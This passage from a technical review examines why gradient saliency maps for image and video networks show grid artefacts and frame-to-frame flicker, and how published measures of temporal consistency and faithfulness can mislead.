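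Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise, which is the basis for their filter, FORGrad. But the result depends on which changes they tried. Suppose the gradient at two neighbouring pixels is (1, 0), and smoothing turns it into (0.5, 0.5):

| Change to the two pixels | Predicted change in S, full gradient | Predicted change in S, smoothed gradient |
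| --- | --- | --- |
| Both brighten by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Only the first brightens by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| The first brightens and the second darkens by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

A smoothed gradient can replace the full one for changes that affect neighbouring pixels in the same way, such as dimming a whole region, but not for changes to single pixels. The test therefore does not show that fine detail is uninformative in general.

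Herdt and colleagues' results suggest that some of the unevenness is real. They used a deletion test, which removes the pixels that a map ranks highest and checks how quickly the class probability falls. For DeepLift maps of hidden layers, averaging the four shifted gradients made the deletion score 16.2% worse, and a trained replacement for the strided layers made it 11.8% worse. They suggest that the original network may depend on fewer pixels because its strided layers weight some pixels more than others. On the reverse test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, the two corrections improved the score by 0.84% and 2.14%.

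A checkerboard can therefore be faithful to the network and still be useless for understanding the scene. Odena and colleagues note that strided layers give some positions many times the gradient of their neighbours, more or less arbitrarily. If one pixel of a gymnast's sleeve is bright and the next is dark, the difference may come only from where each pixel falls on the grid.

### Patch embedding

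Transformers don't usually shrink their maps in stages, but they cut the picture into patches at the start. The patch embedding multiplies the pixels of every patch by the same weight matrix, which is equivalent to a convolution whose width and stride both equal the patch size, often 16 pixels. Each pixel belongs to exactly one patch, so there is no uneven overlap, but the weights on a pixel depend on its position in the patch. As a result, the same fine texture repeats from patch to patch where neighbouring patches receive similar gradients, and the map can change abruptly at patch borders where the gradients differ.

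In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) report grid-like artefacts of this kind in image transformers and trace them to the patch embedding and to the way attention routes information between patches. The artefacts stay fairly similar from one input to another. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering helped an image transformer less than it helped convolutional networks, and they attribute the difference to the transformer's smoother gradients and lack of max-pooling and striding. The artefacts complicate that explanation, since the patch embedding is itself a strided operation, although the gradient passes through it only once.

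### Where video networks shrink time

Pooling and striding can also work along the time axis. In Tran and colleagues' R3D and R(2+1)D, the first two groups of layers keep every time step, and the third, fourth and fifth groups each begin with a stride of 2 in time, so a 16-frame clip is reduced to two time steps. I3D halves the number of time steps at its first convolution and at the last two of its four main max-pooling layers, so 64 frames become eight time steps.

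*VGR-Net* (2017) describes a network that recognizes people by their walk, modeled on C3D, an early 3D convolutional design. The network's first pooling layer shrinks only height and width, and its later ones halve time as well. *T-LEAP* (2021), which tracks the posture of walking cows, reduces its short clips to a single time step by the second max-pooling layer.

Some networks skip frames before the first layer. *Three-stream network for enriched Action Recognition* (2021) describes a slow pathway that takes every sixteenth frame and a fast pathway that takes every second one. Frames that no pathway takes have a gradient of exactly zero, and frames that both take receive gradient from both.

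TSM, TimeSformer and Li and colleagues' VideoMamba don't downsample in time. Other video transformers cut the clip into blocks that span two or more frames. The gradient for each frame in a block passes through its own set of weights, which can produce flicker just as patch embedding produces a spatial grid.

Pooling and striding can reduce the time axis to a single step. The versions of R3D and R(2+1)D that Uchiyama and colleagues examined had only 1 × 4 × 4 positions in the layer they used for Grad-CAM, a method that makes coarse maps from a late layer. The gradient at that layer can't differ between frames, so any difference between frames in the pixel-level map must arise as the gradient travels back through the earlier layers.

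### Flicker on a still video

Suppose a temporal convolution has width 3, stride 2 and weights (0.2, 1.0, 0.3), is centred on the even frames, and receives the same gradient g at each of its outputs. Each even frame receives 1.0g, through the middle weight only. Each odd frame receives 0.3g from the filter position before it and 0.2g from the one after it, or 0.5g in total. The map therefore alternates between 1.0g and 0.5g, away from the ends of the clip, even if every frame is identical. With stride 1, each frame would receive 0.2g + 1.0g + 0.3g = 1.5g, and there would be no flicker. With stride 2, the flicker disappears only if the middle weight equals the sum of the other two.

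Two such layers in a row, with no gates between them, give the pattern 1.0g, 0.4g, 0.5g, 0.35g, which repeats every four frames. Three halvings, as in R3D, can produce a pattern that repeats every eight frames. When overlapping clips start one frame apart, each shared frame falls at a different place in the pattern, so its map can change even though its pixels do not. Each shared frame keeps its place in the pattern if the clips start eight frames apart.

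Temporal max-pooling adds flicker that depends on the content. Suppose a max-pooling layer compares the same feature in two neighbouring frames, with values 0.81 and 0.80. The first frame receives all the gradient, g. If the second frame's value rises to 0.82, perhaps because of a little camera noise, the gradients for the two frames change from (g, 0) to (0, g), even though the layer's output rises by only 0.01. This resembles a gate switching, except that the gradient moves to another frame instead of disappearing. Average-pooling would give each frame 0.5g before and after the change.

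On a perfectly still video, the two values are equal, so the software has to break the tie. If it always picks the first, the map alternates between g and 0.

### The missing measurement

These temporal patterns follow from the arithmetic of the layers. No one appears to have published measurements of how much gradient power video networks have at each temporal frequency, so we don't yet know how strong the patterns are in a trained network, where other layers partly smooth them.

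The closest work is by Lin and colleagues, who applied a cosine transform over height, width and time to filter gradients from R(2+1)D and TSM. They didn't report a spectrum, and they used the same proportional cutoff on all three axes, so their results don't separate flicker from spatial grain. They also took the gradients with respect to a mask over the clip, not its pixels. For images, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) defines the share of gradient power in each band of spatial frequencies. The same calculation along the time axis would give the missing number, the share in each band of temporal frequencies. A clip made of one repeated picture would be a good test because it contains no motion, so any flicker in its map would have to come from the network's layers or from the padding at the ends of the clip.

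Adversarial attacks on video networks provide indirect evidence that sensitivity varies over time. In *Just One Moment* (2020), Hwang, Kim and colleagues fooled action-recognition networks at high rates by inconspicuously changing a single frame, and they attribute this weakness to the networks' structure. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tested attacks that added the same change to every frame and attacks that computed a separate change for each frame. The results indicate that the pattern of changes across frames matters for a successful attack. Some frame-to-frame variation in a gradient map may therefore reflect real sensitivity, but neither experiment shows how much of that variation comes from pooling or striding.

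## Why the maps disagree from one frame to the next

In a gradient map, the entries for a gymnast's arm in frames 7 and 8 are different partial derivatives of S. Nothing in their definition requires them to agree, even when the two frames look alike, so any agreement has to come from the network. Lin and colleagues argue that video explanations should also be judged on spatiotemporal consistency, because methods carried over from images fail to capture motion.

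How well the maps agree across frames also depends on the layer. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026) compared saliency maps for different parts of networks that outline structures in ultrasound videos of the heart. Maps for the temporal bottleneck layer were more consistent from frame to frame than maps for the encoder bottleneck, and their centres moved less. Maps for the final prediction were steadier than both.

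At least six things can make the frames of a map disagree. Some are properties of the network that a faithful map should show, and others come from how people make or compare the maps.

### Content that moves across a fixed grid

The pixel grid stays fixed while the scene moves. If the gymnast's sleeve moves three pixels to the right between frames 7 and 8, its edge goes from an odd column to an even one, and filters with a stride of 2 generally weight those columns differently. In a network that shrinks frames from 112 × 112 to 7 × 7 positions, the full weighting pattern repeats only every 16 pixels, so most movements put the sleeve at a different point in the pattern. The movement can also switch gates, because filters at the sleeve's edge respond to both the sleeve and the wall, and a different part of the wall is now behind the sleeve.

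Comparing maps at a fixed pixel does not separate these effects from movement. If a map's one bright dot stays on the gymnast's hand while the hand moves five pixels per frame, each pixel the dot lands on is bright for only one frame, even though the dot follows the hand. A dot that stayed in the middle of the picture would look steady, even after the gymnast had left that spot.

A fair comparison between frames has to follow the motion. Optical flow estimates how far the content at each pixel moves from one frame to the next. If the flow at pixel p in frame t is u, G_t(p) should be compared with G_{t+1}(p + u), not G_{t+1}(p).

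Uchiyama and colleagues ran into the same problem with occlusion. A cover that stays in one place throughout the clip hides the gymnast in some frames and the wall in others, so they place covers on a regular grid in the first frame and move each one with the optical flow until it leaves the frame.

When maps are compared along the flow, low agreement can come from the flow estimate as well as from the maps. In a very grainy map, where neighbouring pixels are unrelated, a one-pixel error in the flow is enough to make two matching maps look unrelated. Flow also has no correct value where something comes into view or disappears.

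### Filters that respond to change

The simplest filter that detects change subtracts a pixel's value in one frame from its value in the next, S = x2 − x1. The gradient of S with respect to (x1, x2) is (−1, +1), so the map has opposite signs in the two frames. This disagreement is correct, because brightening the pixel in frame 2 raises S and brightening it in frame 1 lowers S.

Averaging the map over time would give (0, 0), as if the pixel didn't matter. If the pixel goes from 0.2 to 0.7, S is 0.5. Replacing frame 2 with a copy of frame 1 removes the change and lowers S to 0. The gradient predicts this drop exactly, as 1 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.5, but the averaged map predicts no drop.

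Saliency maps usually show absolute values, so this gradient would appear as (1, 1), but taking absolute values doesn't remove all such flicker. The filter S = −x1 + 2x2 − x3, which responds to a brief flash, has a gradient with absolute values (1, 2, 1), so the middle frame appears twice as bright as the others.

A viewer can't tell this kind of flicker from the other kinds by watching the map. *Discriminating Spatial and Temporal Relevance in Deep Taylor Decompositions* (2019) tries to separate the importance of motion from that of appearance in 3D networks. Its method sends two relevance signals back through the network and subtracts one from the other.

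### How much networks rely on change

Change detectors might seem a minor cause of flicker if a network hardly uses changes between frames. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022) measured how much networks rely on these changes. The paper calls information static if a single frame contains it, such as colour and texture, and dynamic if detecting it requires several frames, such as motion.

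Their method uses pairs of videos repainted in artistic styles. Two copies of a video in different styles share their motion but not their colours and textures, so a channel that responds similarly to both copies encodes dynamic information. If the copies are instead in the same style with the frames shuffled, they share only static information, and a channel that responds similarly to both encodes that.

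The longer version of the study, *Quantifying and Learning Static vs. Dynamic Information in Deep Spatiotemporal Networks* (Kowal, Siam and colleagues, 2022), gives these shares for the last layer of two networks. SlowOnly takes 8 widely spaced frames, and FastOnly takes 32 closely spaced ones. The Diving48 dataset has videos of 48 kinds of dive, and Something-Something v2 has videos of everyday actions with objects, such as moving something from left to right.

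| Share of channels | Trained on Kinetics-400 | Trained on Diving48 | Trained on Something-Something v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SlowOnly, static | 38.4% | 34.0% | 32.6% |
| SlowOnly, dynamic | 21.4% | 23.1% | 23.6% |
| FastOnly, static | 30.9% | 27.3% | 23.0% |
| FastOnly, dynamic | 27.3% | 23.8% | 28.5% |

These percentages are easy to misread. If c is the average correlation between a channel's responses to the two videos of a pair, the static share is

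exp(c_static) / (exp(c_static) + exp(c_dynamic) + exp(1))

The last term represents pairs of identical videos, which have a correlation of 1 and make up the rest of the 100%. A network that ignored dynamics, with c_static = 1 and c_dynamic = 0, would still get a dynamic share of 15.5%. Working backwards from the table gives SlowOnly on Kinetics correlations of about 0.95 for static pairs and 0.37 for dynamic pairs. Shuffling the frames therefore hardly changes its features. The 0.37 may overstate its use of motion, because repainting a video leaves shapes partly recognizable. Kowal and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate shape from motion.

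Most of the 3D convolutional networks tested had about as many dynamic channels as C2D, whose filters cover only height and width. The main exception was the fast branch of SlowFast, which runs a slow and a fast pathway side by side. The training videos mattered as well. Networks trained and tested on shuffled frames did relatively well on Kinetics and Diving48 but lost more accuracy on Something-Something v2, where many classes differ only in their motion.

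Newer work also suggests that many video networks rely heavily on appearance. *Appearance-free Action Recognition* (2026) trained networks on ordinary action videos and tested them on versions without appearance cues. Accuracy fell sharply for many of them, including some that receive optical flow as input. *SemanticMoments* (2026) attributes this reliance to the labels, because the objects or the scene are often enough to identify the action. The reliance also depends on the task. In *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026), a family of video networks shifted towards static appearance when the task changed from recognizing an action to recognizing who performed it.

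Researchers are also building networks that rely less on appearance. *Disentangling Static and Dynamic Information for Reducing Static Bias in Action Recognition* (2025) uses two transformer streams to separate static from dynamic information. If a network depends more on motion, a correct map of it should, if anything, change sign between frames more often.

Change detectors can contribute much of the flicker even in a network with a strong static bias. Suppose S = x1 + x2 + 5(x2 − x1), with the pixel at 0.50 in frame 1 and 0.51 in frame 2. The first two terms add 1.01 to the score and the change detector adds only 0.05. Yet the gradient is (−4, +6), and its signs differ because of the change detector. Neighbouring frames differ so little that a change detector can have large weights and still produce a small output, so features can be mostly static even when gradients are mostly dynamic.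 Kowal and colleagues measured features, but the corresponding measurement for gradients is missing.

### Frames that can replace one another

Neighbouring frames contain much the same evidence, so the gradient depends on how the network combines the frames. Suppose a network scores each of 16 frames separately, giving frame 7 a score of 0.81 and each of the others 0.80. S can be the mean or the maximum of these scores.

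| | S is the mean | S is the maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slope of S with respect to frame 7's score | 1/16 | 1 |
| Slope with respect to any other frame's score | 1/16 | 0 |
| Fall in S if frame 7's score drops to zero | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Fall in S if all 16 scores drop to zero | 0.80 | 0.81 |

When the network takes the maximum over frames, the map highlights only frame 7, even though removing that frame would barely change the output. The gradients are correct, but they don't show that frame 7 contains evidence the other frames lack.

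Many networks average over frames at the end, which weights the frames equally in that step, but earlier filters can still weight them unevenly. If x1 and x2, the values of the same pixel in two frames, are nearly equal in all the training videos, a filter a·x1 + b·x2 gives almost the same output for any weights with the same sum, so the videos barely constrain the choice of weights. The weights (0.5, 0.5), (1, 0) and (3, −2) all turn two pixels of 0.6 into 0.6, but they produce very different maps. Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours the even split, with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 13 for the three filters, though the small differences between frames can still make the weights uneven.

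How interchangeable a video's frames are depends on the task. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* found that a single frame was enough to recognize people with some success. In *READ*, Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026) tested Li and colleagues' VideoMamba on COIN, a collection of multi-step instructional videos. They kept only the frames that an attribution method ranked highest and blanked out the rest. With a moderate number of frames kept, accuracy could exceed that for the full clip, so some of the blanked frames must have been lowering it. On such videos, a map that gives every frame equal credit would be misleading.

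### Preferred positions in time

A frame's importance can depend on its position in the clip as well as its content. Anders, Montavon and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Understanding Patch-Based Learning by Explaining Predictions* for C3D, a network trained on about a million sports videos. For 1,000 test videos, they squared the gradient at every pixel and calculated each frame's share of the total. An even split over the 16 frames would give each one 6.25%, but the curve they fitted to the average shares puts the first frame at roughly 15% and the middle frames at about 2%. Deep Taylor decomposition also assigned more relevance to the frames at the start and end of the clip.

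With untrained weights, deep Taylor decomposition gave the middle frames more relevance than the border frames, because more connections lead from the middle frames to the output. After training, the border frames had more relevance, so the network's layout alone doesn't explain the pattern. Anders and colleagues suggest that the trained network compensates for the short clips by relying on the border frames, which are the closest available evidence of what happened before and after the clip.

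To test this, they varied the spacing between the frames without retraining the network. The preference for border frames was strong when the clip consisted of one frame repeated 16 times, and it weakened as the spacing grew and the clip covered more of the video. In the repeated clip, all frames are identical, so the uneven shares must come from position. (Doubling the original spacing also raised accuracy by about one percentage point from 60%.)

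VideoMamba's scan order favours the first frame. The classifier uses the final state of a class token, an extra element placed at the start of the sequence. The forward scan reaches this token before any patch, so it carries no information from the patches to the token. The backward scan reaches the token last, immediately after the patches of the first frame.

At each step of the scan, the network multiplies the existing state by a factor that is usually below 1, so older contributions fade. If this factor were always 0.999, a patch in the middle of the first frame, 98 steps from the class token, would keep 91% of its contribution, while one in the middle of the sixteenth frame, 3,038 steps away, would keep 5%. The real factors depend on the input, but the first frame is always closest to the class token.

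Trędowicz and colleagues compared four methods on 300 clips from each collection, counting how often each method gave the first frame the highest importance. Layer-CAM combines gradients with the network's internal activations, and MambaLRP passes relevance backwards using rules made for state-space models. READ, their own method, calculates each patch's contribution to the class token from the scan itself. The table also gives their faithfulness score for ranking whole frames. The score is higher if revealing the top-ranked frames raises the class probability quickly and removing them lowers it quickly. All results are for the middle-sized of three VideoMamba models.

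| Method | First frame highest, Kinetics-400 | Faithfulness, Kinetics-400 | First frame highest, Something-Something v2 | Faithfulness, Something-Something v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer-CAM | 86.7% | 0.049 | 89.3% | 0.095 |
| MambaLRP | 67.0% | 0.139 | 35.7% | 0.184 |
| READ | 28.0% | 0.144 | 6.7% | 0.154 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.7% | 0.074 | 10.7% | 0.081 |
| Random ranking | 6.2% (chance) | −0.024 | 6.2% (chance) | −0.025 |

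Layer-CAM, MambaLRP and Integrated Gradients selected the first frame more often than chance in all nine combinations of model size and video dataset. The comparison doesn't include the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients, the method most similar to it, selected the first frame much less often than Layer-CAM did. The frequency also depends on model size. On Kinetics-400, Layer-CAM selected the first frame only 36.7% of the time with the smallest model.

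Part of the preference does not depend on content, since it also appears in clips of pure noise. Across 40 such clips, the correlation between a frame's importance and its position in the clip was −0.51 for MambaLRP, −0.50 for Layer-CAM and −0.29 for READ with the Kinetics model, so importance tended to decline from the first frame to the last. With the Something-Something model, the correlation was −0.72 for MambaLRP and close to zero for READ.

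A first-frame peak may still be correct. If early frames have more influence on the class token, a faithful map should show that. A more even spread over time also doesn't prove that a map is more faithful. MambaLRP chose the first frame far more often than READ did, but its faithfulness score was almost the same on Kinetics-400 and higher on Something-Something v2. Integrated Gradients had the weakest preference for the first frame on Kinetics-400, and its faithfulness score was low.

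### Rescaling each frame separately

Dividing each frame's map by its own maximum for display can make a region flicker even when its gradient stays the same. Suppose the gymnast's arm has a gradient of 0.02 in both frame 7 and frame 8. In frame 7, 0.02 is also the highest value, so the arm appears at full brightness, 1.0. In frame 8, a single pixel on the wall reaches 0.20, so the arm appears at 0.1.

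Dividing by the maximum of the whole clip gives 0.1 in both frames. Capping each frame at its 99th percentile partly fixes the problem. A frame of 112 × 112 pixels has about 125 pixels above that cap, so one bright pixel doesn't affect the scaling, but a few hundred still do.

Rescaling each frame separately also hides real differences in gradient strength between frames, such as larger gradients in the first frame. Scaling over the whole clip preserves these differences, but frames with weak gradients look very dark.

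Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's channels by their average gradients, involves a similar but less visible choice. *Interpreting video features* (2020) adapts it to video by calculating separate weights for each time step. If a network averages its last features over space and time and then applies one linear layer, the weights for those features are the same at every time step, so the choice makes no difference. In a recurrent network the weights can differ between time steps, so two frames with identical activations can receive different maps.

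### Sliding the clip window

Each clip of a longer video has its own S, so when two overlapping clips share a frame, that frame's two maps are derivatives of different functions. If 16-frame clips start eight frames apart, eight of the 15 other frames in the clip are different. The shared frame also has a different position in each clip, which matters if the network gives some positions more weight than others. Joining the maps of separate clips into one long video can make the brightness jump at each seam.

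Anders and colleagues found that a clip's position in the video also affects how relevance is distributed across its frames. They measured the slope of relevance from the first frame of a clip to the last. The slope was high for clips starting at frames 0, 8 and 16 of a video, then low and steady for later starts. Opening titles are a likely reason, since they contain little evidence about the sport.

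Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, tested overlapping windows more directly, though on sensor readings and similar data instead of video. They placed the same stretch of data at the start, middle or end of a longer window and filled the rest with random noise. They then compared a method's rankings of those data points across the three positions using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table shows the results for Integrated Gradients.

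| Network | Kendall's tau, lowest to highest of five datasets |
| --- | --- |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.05 to 0.19 |
| Transformer | 0.03 to 0.32 |
| LSTM | 0.77 to 0.95 |

The LSTM's rankings agree closely because its maps concentrate on the last time steps regardless of where the real data lie, so later points usually rank higher. The maps often miss the real data, which are the only informative part of the input. When Balestra and colleagues checked how many of the top-ranked points fell on the real data, the LSTM's share under Integrated Gradients was between 17% and 46%.

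The disagreement may be smaller in video. Random noise differs from the real data far more than one stretch of a video differs from the next, so it probably switches many more gates.

Some disagreement between windows is also correct, because the video's content changes. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) explains video classifications by named concepts, such as "bagel", instead of pixels. On UCF101, an average of 92% of a window's four most important concepts were also in the top four for the whole video, but the average was only 67% on Breakfast, a collection of cooking videos with several stages.

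### Which disagreements belong to the network

Of the six causes, only per-frame rescaling comes entirely from the procedure. Change detectors, the split of credit between similar frames, and preferred positions come from the network, although an attribution method can exaggerate them. Movement and sliding windows involve both the network and the procedure. When an object moves, the network's grid and gates treat it differently, and comparing fixed pixels adds further disagreement. With sliding windows, each map can be correct for its window, but the person making the map chooses the window.

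| Cause | Source | A way to check for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving content | Both | Compare along the optical flow instead of at fixed pixels |
| Change detectors | Network | Replace a frame with its neighbour and see whether S changes as the signed map predicts |
| Interchangeable frames | Network | Blank one frame, then all the similar frames together |
| Preferred positions | Network, sometimes exaggerated by the method | Make a map of one repeated picture or of pure noise |
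| Separate rescaling | Procedure | Use one scale for the whole clip |
| Sliding window | Both | Compare the maps of one frame in overlapping clips |

When a clip repeats one picture and all its maps are displayed on the same scale, neither movement nor the display can make the maps flicker. Any flicker that remains comes from the network or the attribution method. Smoothing the maps across frames would make this flicker less visible, but it would also remove the opposite signs that show the network responds to change.

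## How consistency across frames is measured and what the measurements show

Researchers have no standard measure of temporal consistency. Some published scores called "temporal consistency" never compare one frame's map with the next, so a method can look steady on one measure and erratic on another. Papers often report consistency alongside faithfulness scores, which measure a different property.

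### Insertion and deletion curves

The usual test of faithfulness rebuilds a clip piece by piece, in the order of importance that the map gives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, applied it to video. They started from a baseline input made of the average of the training data, for which the network gives the class a probability near zero. They then restored the highest-ranked patches of 7 × 7 pixels, ran the network, restored the next patches, and continued until the clip was complete. At step l the network receives

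X_l = H_l · X + (1 − H_l) · B

where B is the baseline input and H_l is 1 for restored pixels and 0 for the rest. The insertion score is the class probability averaged over all steps, which is the area under the curve. A high score means that the network recognized the action from the top-ranked patches alone. Deletion starts from the full clip and removes the highest-ranked patches first, so a low area is better.

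Neither score compares the maps of neighbouring frames. Suppose a network can name the action from one clear view of the gymnast. If a map puts all its weight on her in frame 7, insertion restores that view first. If a map spreads its weight evenly over her in all 16 frames, insertion restores a small piece of her in every frame and needs about 16 times as many patches to complete any one view. The first map therefore gets the higher insertion score, even though it is dark in the other 15 frames.

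Maps that hardly change over time can also score well. For R(2+1)D on Something-Something v2, Li and colleagues measured an insertion score of 0.54 for Grad-CAM and 0.50 for XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of pixels, compared with 0.25 for the plain gradient and 0.11 for random maps. Yet they describe the Grad-CAM and XRAI maps as having very low sensitivity to changes between frames.

Grain itself may lower the insertion score. Li and colleagues suggest that smooth maps score well because they restore connected regions, which make the network respond sooner. A grainy map restores scattered patches, producing a video unlike any in the training set. Part of the gap between smooth and grainy maps may therefore come from the shape of the restored regions rather than from a better ranking.

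Deletion is more vulnerable to this problem. Li and colleagues ranked five attribution methods on each clip and checked whether the rankings agreed from clip to clip, giving less weight to clips on which random maps beat many of the methods. This check assumes that the best method is the same for every clip, which need not be true. The rankings agreed much less under deletion than under insertion, and under deletion random maps scored better than Grad-CAM on average. Li and colleagues argue that this happens because scattered holes can fool a network even when they cover nothing important. These results weaken one piece of evidence from Lin and colleagues, whose own method, F-EP, had the best deletion curve.

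Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) use "deletion" differently in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, where the deletion curve removes the lowest-ranked features first. This is insertion in reverse, so the areas under the two curves contain the same information if both tests fill in missing features the same way. In practice, though, researchers often use a blurred picture for insertion and a constant for deletion.

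Møller and colleagues also show that the ranking with the best insertion area gives the best set of every size only if each best set contains all the smaller best sets. Video can easily violate this condition. For the class "moving something from left to right", the most useful single frame might be the middle one, while the most useful pair might be the first and last.

### Overlap with annotated boxes

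Lin and colleagues proposed a measure called Spatiotemporal Consistency (STC) because they found no existing one that suited video explanations. It uses boxes that annotators drew around the person or object in each frame:

STC = Σ 1[O(t, i, j) = 1 and M(t, i, j) ≥ τ]

Here O is 1 inside the box and 0 outside, M is the map, τ is a threshold, and the sum runs over every pixel of every frame. The score counts the pixels inside the boxes where the map meets the threshold. The reasoning is that the boxes follow the person, so a map that also follows the person will overlap with them.

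The formula is a raw count, but Lin and colleagues report percentages without giving the divisor. The number of pixels in the boxes seems the more likely divisor, which would make the score the share of the boxes that the map's bright pixels cover. If they had divided by the number of bright pixels instead, the plain gradient's score of 0.4% would mean that almost none of its bright pixels fell on the person, which doesn't fit the other results below.

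Under that reading, a map that is bright everywhere scores 100%. A map that covers the left half of the box in odd frames and the right half in even frames scores 50%, the same as a map that stays on the left half. A perfect score requires the map to cover the person in every frame, but any lower score can come from either a steady map or a flickering one.

Sparse maps score near zero no matter where their pixels fall. If the boxes fill a fifth of a 16-frame clip at 112 × 112 pixels, they contain about 40,000 pixels. A score of 0.4% means about ten pixels per frame exceeded the threshold inside the box. The score would be the same even if all ten stayed on the gymnast's hand throughout the clip.

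The table shows these scores beside two measures from Li and colleagues, who also used R(2+1)D and UCF101-24, the part of UCF101 that has boxes. The two groups may not have used the same trained weights. The pointing game is the percentage of maps whose brightest point falls in the box or within seven pixels of it. STEP, F-EP and Extremal Perturbation all fit a mask to the clip.

| Method | STC | Pointing game | Insertion score |
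| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random map | not reported | not reported | 0.21 |
| Plain gradient | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.5% | 40.9% | 0.70 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.8% | 42.3% | 0.73 |
| Grad-CAM | 28.9% | 48.3% | 0.74 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 63.8% | not reported | not reported |
| STEP | 63.8% | 56.1% | 0.80 |
| F-EP | 67.0% | not reported | not reported |

STEP's STC is about 160 times the plain gradient's, but its pointing score is less than twice as high and its insertion score only a third higher. So most of the gap in STC probably comes from how many pixels are bright in each map. Fitted masks have values near 1 over a whole region, whereas a gradient map has a few very large values and many small ones.

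Lin and colleagues' faithfulness scores have the same weakness. They masked the clip with each map and measured how often the network still recognized the action. Accuracy was 6.0% with the plain gradient and 73.4% with F-EP. A map with ten bright pixels per frame hides almost the whole clip, so low accuracy doesn't show that it ranks the pixels badly.

A faithful map can also have a low STC. On TSM, maps from the Grad-CAM variant Grad-CAM++ preserved the highest accuracy of the eight methods (74.8%) but had an STC of only 17.4%. F-EP had a higher STC (74.6%) but a lower accuracy (71.0%). Lin and colleagues point out that the scene often reveals the action in UCF101-24, so the network doesn't need to rely on the person.

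### Variation in a localization score

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Video Explainability Methods via Anomaly Localization*, Zhang, Joukovsky and Deligiannis (2023) found gradient-based maps steadier than the alternatives. They trained I3D on 20-frame clips of pedestrian surveillance footage to detect unusual events, such as a car or skater appearing, and then tested eight attribution methods on 40 clips.

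For each frame that showed an anomaly, they computed the AUC, which is the probability that a random pixel on the anomaly has a higher attribution than a random pixel elsewhere. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and no threshold is needed. Their measure of stability is the coefficient of variation:

C_v = standard deviation of the AUC over frames / mean AUC over frames

A low value means the map locates the anomaly about equally well in every frame. The table's last two columns show faithfulness as the change from the original class probability, so a good map has a large change under deletion and a small one under insertion.

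| Method | Mean AUC | C_v | Change under deletion | Change under insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.628 | 0.065 | 0.003 | 0.575 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.682 | 0.067 | 0.142 | 0.303 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.682 | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.317 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.725 | 0.078 | 0.074 | 0.376 |
| Occlusion, large windows | 0.751 | 0.121 | 0.299 | 0.146 |
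| LIME | 0.726 | 0.134 | 0.282 | 0.141 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.675 | 0.155 | 0.192 | 0.099 |
| Occlusion, small windows | 0.587 | 0.241 | 0.201 | 0.101 |

The first four methods use gradients, and the other four hide parts of the clip and rerun the network. (Zhang and colleagues list GradientSHAP with the second group, although it averages gradients.) All four gradient-based methods had a lower C_v than any of the others, but they were less faithful on both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each rectifier, was the steadiest and the least faithful. Zhang and colleagues note that it tends to behave like an edge detector, and edges stay on a moving object regardless of what the network has learned about the object.

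They attribute the higher variation of the other methods partly to random sampling. That can apply to LIME and KernelSHAP, but occlusion slides its windows in a fixed pattern. Its large windows lasted ten frames and moved ten frames at a time, so each map had only two different slices, each repeated for ten frames. Its C_v was still almost twice that of Integrated Gradients, probably because the anomaly moved while the map stayed still.

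C_v can also make an inconsistent map look consistent. If the anomaly fills 500 of the 37,446 pixels in a frame, a map of pure noise, redrawn for every frame, has an average AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.013. The resulting C_v of 0.026 is better than that of all eight methods. C_v measures how evenly a map performs over time, so a map can score well even when its pixel values disagree completely from one frame to the next.

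### How location can be stable when pixels are not

The surveillance result is consistent with the noisy maps that Lin and colleagues published, because a map can locate a subject about equally well in every frame while its individual pixels flicker. Suppose each pixel on the gymnast has a 30% chance of being bright and each pixel on the wall has a 10% chance, independently in each frame. The AUC is about 0.60 in every frame because the randomness averages out over thousands of pixels. But only 30% of the bright pixels on the gymnast are still bright one frame later, which is no more than expected by chance.

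STC would be 30% for this map because 30% of the gymnast's pixels exceed the threshold. Real gradient maps can score far lower because their brightest values are so rare. The AUC ranks all the pixels, including the faint ones, so it can show that the gymnast's pixels tend to be brighter than the wall's even when almost none reach the threshold.

The two experiments also differ in their networks, footage and methods. Zhang and colleagues did not test the plain gradient, and a mean AUC of 0.68 for Integrated Gradients is only moderate.

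Trędowicz and colleagues separately checked location on 300 Something-Something clips with boxes around the hands and objects. Integrated Gradients placed 64% of its positive attribution inside the boxes for the middle-sized VideoMamba, compared with 49% for random values. Its brightest pixel fell inside a box in 70% of frames, the same rate as for a fixed map that always highlighted the centre of the picture. Annotated objects tend to be near the centre, so some agreement with the boxes is weak evidence of the map's quality.

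### Finding the right moment

Integrated Gradients has more difficulty locating the relevant frames in time. Annotators marked when each step of a procedure begins and ends in COIN's instructional videos. Trędowicz and colleagues averaged each frame's map to get one importance value per frame, then measured how much of the positive importance fell within the annotated step. The table gives results for the middle-sized model on 300 clips.

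| Method | Positive importance in the step | Top frame in the step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random values | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Layer-CAM | 34.4% | 17.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 50.2% | 46.0% |
| MambaLRP | 55.0% | 47.3% |
| READ | 59.5% | 53.3% |

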